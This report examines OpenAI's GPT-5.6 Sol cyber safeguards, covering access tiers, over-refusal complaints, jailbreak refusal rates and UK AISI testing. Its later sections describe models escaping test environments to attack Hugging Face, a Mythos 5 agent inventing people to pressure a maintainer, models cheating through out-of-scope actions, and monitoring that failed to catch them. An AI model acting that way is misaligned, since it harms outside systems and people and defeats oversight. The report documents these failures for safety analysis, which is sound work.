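Members of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme are exempt from some of these limits. The programme is older than GPT-5.6, since OpenAI discussed the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex when introducing it. Members can use Sol to check whether reported vulnerabilities are real, analyse malware, write rules for detecting attacks, and test patches. Individuals verify their identity and request access, while organisations apply for their teams.

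Since 1 June, individual members using the most capable and permissive models have also had to turn on Advanced Account Security, which requires phishing-resistant sign-in methods. Those who don't turn it on return to default access. Organisations can instead attest that their own sign-on system resists phishing, according to OpenAI's May post *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The rule makes sense because a criminal who stole a verified account would also get its extra permissions.

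In May, OpenAI said its safeguards would continue to block trusted-access members from credential theft, stealth, persistence (keeping a foothold in a system after breaking in), malware deployment and the exploitation of other people's systems. The July card says only that trusted access does not permit the "highest-risk categories of assistance".

In the card's passage on Trusted Access, OpenAI says it is taking steps to restrict access for "high-risk entities" and in "high-risk jurisdictions". It does not name the entities or jurisdictions, and it is unclear whether the restrictions cover only the programme or the models in general. By November, OpenAI was telling applicants that the programme was not available in every region, but it did not list the regions.

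### The same request from an ordinary user and a verified defender

OpenAI's May post gives an example with answers from GPT-5.5, not Sol. A user asks for a proof of concept, which is a small program that demonstrates an attack. It targets a published flaw in React Server Components, which developers use to build websites. Defenders need programs like this to check a repair, because an attack that worked before the patch should fail afterwards. A criminal could use the same program to attack unpatched websites.

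A user with default access may see only a notice that the system has flagged the chat for possible cybersecurity risk, with a suggestion to rephrase the request or apply for Trusted Access. If the model does answer, it declines to write the exploit and offers safer help, such as a scanner that checks for affected versions or rules for spotting attacks in server logs.

For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit, a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, and instructions for using both.

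The user then asks the model to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 declines, even for the verified defender, and offers instead to help check systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model that OpenAI was previewing with a smaller group, writes a tool for attacking the live target and tests it on the local server.

An ordinary Sol user would probably get much the same refusal as the GPT-5.5 user, since OpenAI made the default safeguards stricter for Sol. The example also shows a weakness of identity checks, which can establish who is asking but not whether that person has permission to attack a particular website. OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that wider access would require more confidence about which systems people were targeting and whether the work was authorised.

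### Blocks on legitimate work

In the July card, OpenAI admitted that its stricter safeguards "can create friction for benign users". According to its help page from the preview period, an affected user sees a message about additional safety checks and waits, sometimes only to get the notice "This content can't be shown".

An account with many recent requests that look risky may get extra checks on everything it sends to Sol or Terra, including requests that have nothing to do with security. OpenAI says these checks are temporary, but new activity that looks risky can extend them. They can also carry over between Codex and ChatGPT. A penetration tester, who attacks systems with the owner's permission, could easily get slow answers to everyday questions as a result.

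The consequences can be worse for companies that use the API. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page of rules for developers, a customer whose traffic crosses the thresholds may temporarily lose access to the models. The whole organisation may lose access if it has not given each user a separate identifier. Customers who think OpenAI has made a mistake can ask support to restore access before a seven-day period ends.

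OpenAI's main concession to wrongly blocked users is the option to retry on Luna, a weaker model that does not use the additional checks that slow down Sol. OpenAI says that when the option appears, the model changes only if the user agrees. Retrying works well enough when an easy question is blocked by mistake, but it helps less with difficult security work because Luna scored below even GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges. Luna also has its own safeguards, so retrying does not give users unguarded access.

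Security workers complained soon after the launch. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), a post on a personal blog about Codex, lists two reports that users filed on GitHub in July. One user wrote that GPT-5.6's classifiers interrupted legitimate defensive work and made the Codex app "operationally unusable". The other, on 11 July, reported that the safeguards repeatedly hid authorised defensive work on locally stored code. The post also lists a similar complaint from May, so false alarms did not begin with Sol.

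Two complaints are too few to show how common the problem was. OpenAI expects its API safeguards to affect "only a small portion of traffic", but that portion could include a large share of legitimate security work. If legitimate security requests made up 1% of all traffic and the safeguards wrongly blocked one in five of them, those blocks would affect only 0.2% of all traffic.

Many defenders were getting high refusal rates from leading models in general, not only OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* calls refusal rates the security sector's "standing complaint".

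### The August versions of Sol and Luna

On 6 August, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with new versions of Sol and Luna. Plus and Pro subscribers got the new Sol, with a slider for how much effort it puts into an answer. Free and Go users also got a new default model, evidently Luna. More people could therefore use a GPT-5.6 model, but OpenAI did not change the safeguards or the High cyber rating.

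The July versions stayed in Codex and ChatGPT Work. Codex is better suited to agentic hacking than everyday chat is, and anyone who attempted it there in August would still have been using the July release of Sol, with any weaknesses OpenAI had not yet fixed.

### Fewer limits for approved defenders

OpenAI loosened the rules for some users four days later. It split access under Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, into two tiers (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders Sol without the system-level guardrails that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives them specialised models, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained to find and exploit flaws and to refuse fewer risky requests.

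OpenAI measured how often each model completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system or developing a chain of exploits:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the guardrails made almost no difference here because Sol itself still refused nearly every request. Blue probably helps more with routine defensive work that the guardrails had blocked by mistake, but OpenAI gives no completion rates for that work.

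Blue is nearly as safe as ordinary access only when users ask plainly, without a jailbreak. A dishonest Blue member with a jailbreak like the best one from OpenAI's automated search, which only the monitors stopped, would face much less resistance than an ordinary user.

OpenAI therefore depends heavily on identity checks, account monitoring and legal attestations. In August it said that every individual member would need a hardware security key from 1 September, but it later gave existing members until 1 October. OpenAI acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, but argued that defenders needed them before attackers began using AI on a large scale.

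Red allows more than the limits OpenAI described in May. In one August example, a user asks for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password-storage prompts and decrypts the browser's cookies, which can contain login sessions. Sol refuses with or without the guardrails, as does GPT-5.5-Cyber, but GPT-5.6-Cyber complies.

A professional might need such a tool for an authorised test, but a thief could use it to steal accounts. OpenAI had listed credential theft among the things it would block even for trusted users. At the highest level of access, the limit now seems to depend more on whether the user has permission than on the technique. OpenAI's rules for the programme also prohibit members from compromising systems without authorisation.

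### Tighter access to newer models

The August changes made Sol more useful to approved defenders, but OpenAI was more cautious with some of its later models. By late November, its access rules were:

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
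| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

These rules disadvantage independent researchers most, because individuals can apply for Blue but not Red. They can get Sol with fewer refusals, but on GPT-6.2 Astra they face the same refusals as any other customer. OpenAI says it is working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue.

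OpenAI leaves the extra permissions off by default, even for approved members, and an administrator has to enable them for each approved group or project. Some safeguards can still block or slow a request after that, so OpenAI's August statement that Blue "removes" Sol's guardrails seems a little too absolute.

Some Blue members also lost access when OpenAI removed approval from individual accounts after finding a technical error in its verification process. OpenAI apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

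### Whether the finding affected access

OpenAI has not publicly attributed any of these access changes to UK AISI's jailbreaks. The July card links them only to improved safeguards, and OpenAI's August post does not mention the institute. Trusted Access and its account-security rule both came before the disclosure, so it cannot have caused them.

The finding also seems unlikely to have prompted OpenAI to remove some of Sol's safeguards in August. UK AISI had shown that people could get past those safeguards, which would be a reason to strengthen them. OpenAI gave other reasons for the change, including the need to prepare for automated attacks and complaints from researchers about refusals by GPT-5.5-Cyber.

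The later models' greater hacking ability is a simpler explanation for their stricter rules than the Institute's finding. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, one level above Sol, and requires customers to list the network addresses they will use before it accepts their requests. The finding may still have encouraged the stricter rules, since it gave OpenAI a reason to rely less on safeguards and more on knowing its users.

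## What later tests and incidents showed

UK AISI has tested GPT-5.6 Sol at least twice since the July disclosure, both times with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. Those tests measured what Sol can do and how it behaves, so they don't show whether OpenAI's fixes for the jailbreaks worked. Neither the institute nor OpenAI appears to have published results from a new attempt to break Sol's full set of safeguards.

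Sol was also involved in two widely reported incidents in July, in which AI models attacked or misused real outside systems during tests. Testers had deliberately weakened the safeguards, and the models then went beyond their tasks on their own, without anyone jailbreaking them.

### OpenAI's later jailbreak tests

OpenAI tested Sol against jailbreaks again, but without the production monitors. It reported the results in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card, first published on 3 September, covers a more capable model and was later expanded to cover smaller related models.

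| Model | Cyber jailbreak prompts refused | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 51.9–62.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 53.9–64.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 75.4–83.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 83.8–90.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 88.4–94.4% |

AI attackers wrote these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, which partly explains the low scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra's high score probably reflects more than familiarity with the attacks.

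Even with Astra's score, a persistent attacker would have decent odds against the model alone. If attempts were independent, Astra would refuse ten in a row about 41% of the time (0.915^10), so the attacker would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Sol would refuse all ten only about 0.5% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and these prompts were unusually hard, but the calculation shows why OpenAI still needs monitors and action against accounts.

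### Safeguard tests of the GPT-6 models

OpenAI also attacked Astra with its safeguards running. Cyber jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer produced qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, and neither did systematic variations on known attacks. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits. The company says it mitigated them.

OpenAI does not identify the earlier jailbreaks it reran, but they may well include UK AISI's, because OpenAI had said that it adds reported attacks to its regular tests. If they do, this rerun is the closest thing to a published follow-up to the July finding, though it tested a different model.

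OpenAI had also changed its testing method. In July it described its automated search as black-box, but much of its internal red-teaming for Astra used the model's chain of thought and the confidential safeguard policies. UK AISI had used similar inside information to break Sol's safeguards, so OpenAI's testing conditions were now closer to the institute's. OpenAI does not credit UK AISI with the change, though it would be a sensible lesson to draw from July.

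Four private organisations with grey-box access found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria. This was a better result than Sol's, since private testers of GPT-5.6 had found problems that needed fixing. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks of Astra.

The safeguards chapter for Astra has no paragraph like the July one on UK AISI. The institute's published contributions cover the model's behaviour and how well monitors can follow its reasoning. Either UK AISI did not attack Astra's safeguards before launch, or it did and neither side published the result.

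Lack of time is one possible reason. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said outside evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model before launch and now sometimes get as little as five days, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*. Apollo Research had three days with Astra. A tester could find a jailbreak in that time, but would struggle to go through the same cycle of attack, repair and new attack as UK AISI did with Sol.

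On 22 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with the same set of safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. New models were therefore still using the general design that UK AISI had beaten in every round more than two months earlier. OpenAI had probably patched the safeguards in the meantime, and the new models refused more jailbreak prompts on their own, but UK AISI has not published a test of the new models with these safeguards.

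OpenAI released the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI had seen jailbreak resistance get worse in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and responded by adjusting what the models refuse in high-risk areas. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, considered the problem only partly mitigated.

UK AISI's latest published test of GPT-6.2 Astra, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was released on 1 December. It covers those two models and GPT-5.6 Sol, also with cyber safeguards disabled on all three. The institute ran them on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Unlike the designers of The Last Ones, Zero Energy's designers did not deliberately plant a route in.

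GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy test network in all 12 attempts (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. A setup error had given the model a head start, and no security team was defending the network, but UK AISI had still expected the test to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026). A universal jailbreak of Astra would give attackers far more hacking ability than one of Sol did in July, so the lack of a published test of Astra's safeguards is more worrying.

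### Pliny the Liberator's claim

On 24 July, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a jailbreak that worked on all leading models, and promised to disclose it. If the claim is true, this jailbreak works on more models than those UK AISI found, which concerned only one.

To check such a claim, outsiders would need to see the same technique get prohibited help from several companies' finished products while the companies' monitors were running. UK AISI's blog posts up to late October include no such confirmation. OpenAI's September account of its work on jailbreaks does not mention the claim or the promised disclosure. It is unclear whether Pliny gave the companies the details privately, and the claim alone is weak evidence about Sol.

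### Models that went beyond their task

The incidents below differ from jailbreaks, in which the user wants the prohibited help. The testers wanted the model to solve a hacking exercise, but it targeted systems outside the exercise.

| | UK AISI's jailbreaks | Hugging Face break-in | UK AISI test incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the prohibited activity? | Human testers | The models | The models |
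| State of the cyber safeguards | Running | Reduced for testing | Cyber classifiers off |
| Models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model | Mythos 5 and Sol |
| Real outside systems | None reported | Part of Hugging Face's live infrastructure | Public accounts and services |
| Made public | 9 July | Sol's role on 21 July | Early August |

The two kinds of failure are still related. UK AISI notes that cyber classifiers are also meant to block a model's unsanctioned activity. A jailbreak that gets past them could therefore remove a protection against such activity, and a criminal's agent might attack targets the criminal had not chosen. This is an inference, since neither incident involved a jailbreak.

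### The Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios dated the attack to the week before. The models had been attempting a hacking challenge in a closed test environment. They broke out, apparently because they had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and used stolen credentials and software flaws to reach part of the company's live systems.

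OpenAI had intentionally reduced the models' cyber safeguards for the test. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it believed, based on retrospective testing, that the production safeguards in use at the time would have prevented the incident. That is some reassurance about ordinary use of Sol. But it is poor evidence that those safeguards would block a jailbreak, because a jailbreak is designed to fool them and nothing OpenAI has published suggests that the models in this incident were trying to.

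Strict safeguards also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face's staff ran into the guardrails of American models while analysing the attack, so they used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

OpenAI later built a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark involved in the break-in. It planted an unauthorised shortcut in each test environment and ran the models without production safeguards. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI chose the tasks for their difficulty, so Sol's rate would presumably be much lower in everyday work.

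On the same day as OpenAI's disclosure, UK AISI reported the same problem in its cyber evaluations, where every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat by taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7.8% of runs, less often than Sol.

### The UK AISI test incident

A few days later, the institute had an incident of its own while comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. The testers had given the agents internet access to download tools, and had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability.

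According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 runs between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admitted that the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

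Sol's part was smaller. It used an access token that another company's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside services. It also made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that the server setup had not worked and that there was no evidence that any real system had contacted it.

Sol engaged in misconduct in 1 of 35 runs (about 3%), and Mythos 5 in 9 of 43 (about 21%). The runs were not independent, which makes the gap less reliable as evidence that Sol behaves better. Some agents found and reused accounts and materials left by earlier ones, so one agent's misconduct could encourage more.

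UK AISI gave several explanations:

- The task was hard, and a faulty prompt in some runs made the agent believe that no permitted solution existed.
- The instructions named the networks the agents could attack, but did not explain how they could use the open internet.
- The institute had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran. Its general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

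The faulty prompt is only part of the explanation, because some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

A publicity stunt seems unlikely here, because UK AISI does not sell the models and its report exposed serious weaknesses in its own testing. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected incidents like these were stunts to show off powerful models.

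OpenAI disclosed another incident in the same post. Irregular had meant to isolate its tests from the internet but had misconfigured them, and the fictional target in one exercise shared its name with a real website. An OpenAI model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the test. OpenAI does not say whether the model was Sol.

### Was the next model better behaved?

OpenAI's shortcut test suggests that Astra was much better than Sol at staying within its task. But before Astra's release, UK AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than Sol or GPT-5.5 (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). A supply-chain attack reaches its victims by corrupting software they rely on.

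The institute had based the scenarios on the recent incidents. Cyber classifiers were off, and another AI system simulated every outside service. OpenAI reported that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives a higher headline figure, probably because that figure covers a different set of scenarios.

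Both results can be right, because OpenAI tested whether a model would attack a planted shortcut in its test environment, while UK AISI tested whether it would go after outside software projects. Astra also often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in them. If it attacks only when it has good reason to think they are simulated, the simulations overstate the danger. UK AISI was still investigating this. The drop from 60 to 2 also suggests that clear instructions prevent much, but not all, of the behaviour.

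### Effects on Sol's safeguards, access and official treatment

The clearest changes after the incidents were in how OpenAI develops and tests models. Following the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, tightened isolation and network controls, and expanded monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August. It then launched Astra with a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a task.

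In its post on the UK AISI incident, OpenAI promised to review how it approves outside tests that involve internet access or lowered safeguards. The review would also cover monitoring, credential handling and when testers must stop. OpenAI also wanted clearer rules for reporting incidents, possibly because UK AISI detected the activity on 28 July but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August that its models were involved.

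Neither this post nor OpenAI's September account describes a change to Sol's public safeguards in response to the incidents. OpenAI kept the July safeguards in its August versions of Sol and Luna, which suggests that it did not tighten general access.

The best-documented government changes are UK AISI's own. The institute started building finer network controls for its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. It now requires testers to justify internet access, and it planned an independent review by METR. In October it published updates on the security work and on why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

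These measures could also affect future jailbreak testing. Testers must leave the safeguards on while they look for a jailbreak, but once they find one that works on long agentic tasks, they have a capable agent with its safeguards bypassed. They need to contain that agent as carefully as one whose classifiers they have switched off.

In the US, the incidents led to the House Democrats' August letters, but to no publicly reported restriction on Sol.

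### Criminal use of a Sol jailbreak

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a criminal using a jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol in an attack. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't count, because OpenAI's own models carried it out during a test. UK AISI also said in its incident report that there was no clear indication of similar agent behaviour outside testing.

The lack of known cases is only modest evidence that the safeguards worked. Victims can rarely tell which model an attacker used, and criminals would keep a working jailbreak secret. OpenAI has not published how many Sol accounts it has restricted or banned for hacking, so outsiders can't tell how often people have tried to use the model for it.
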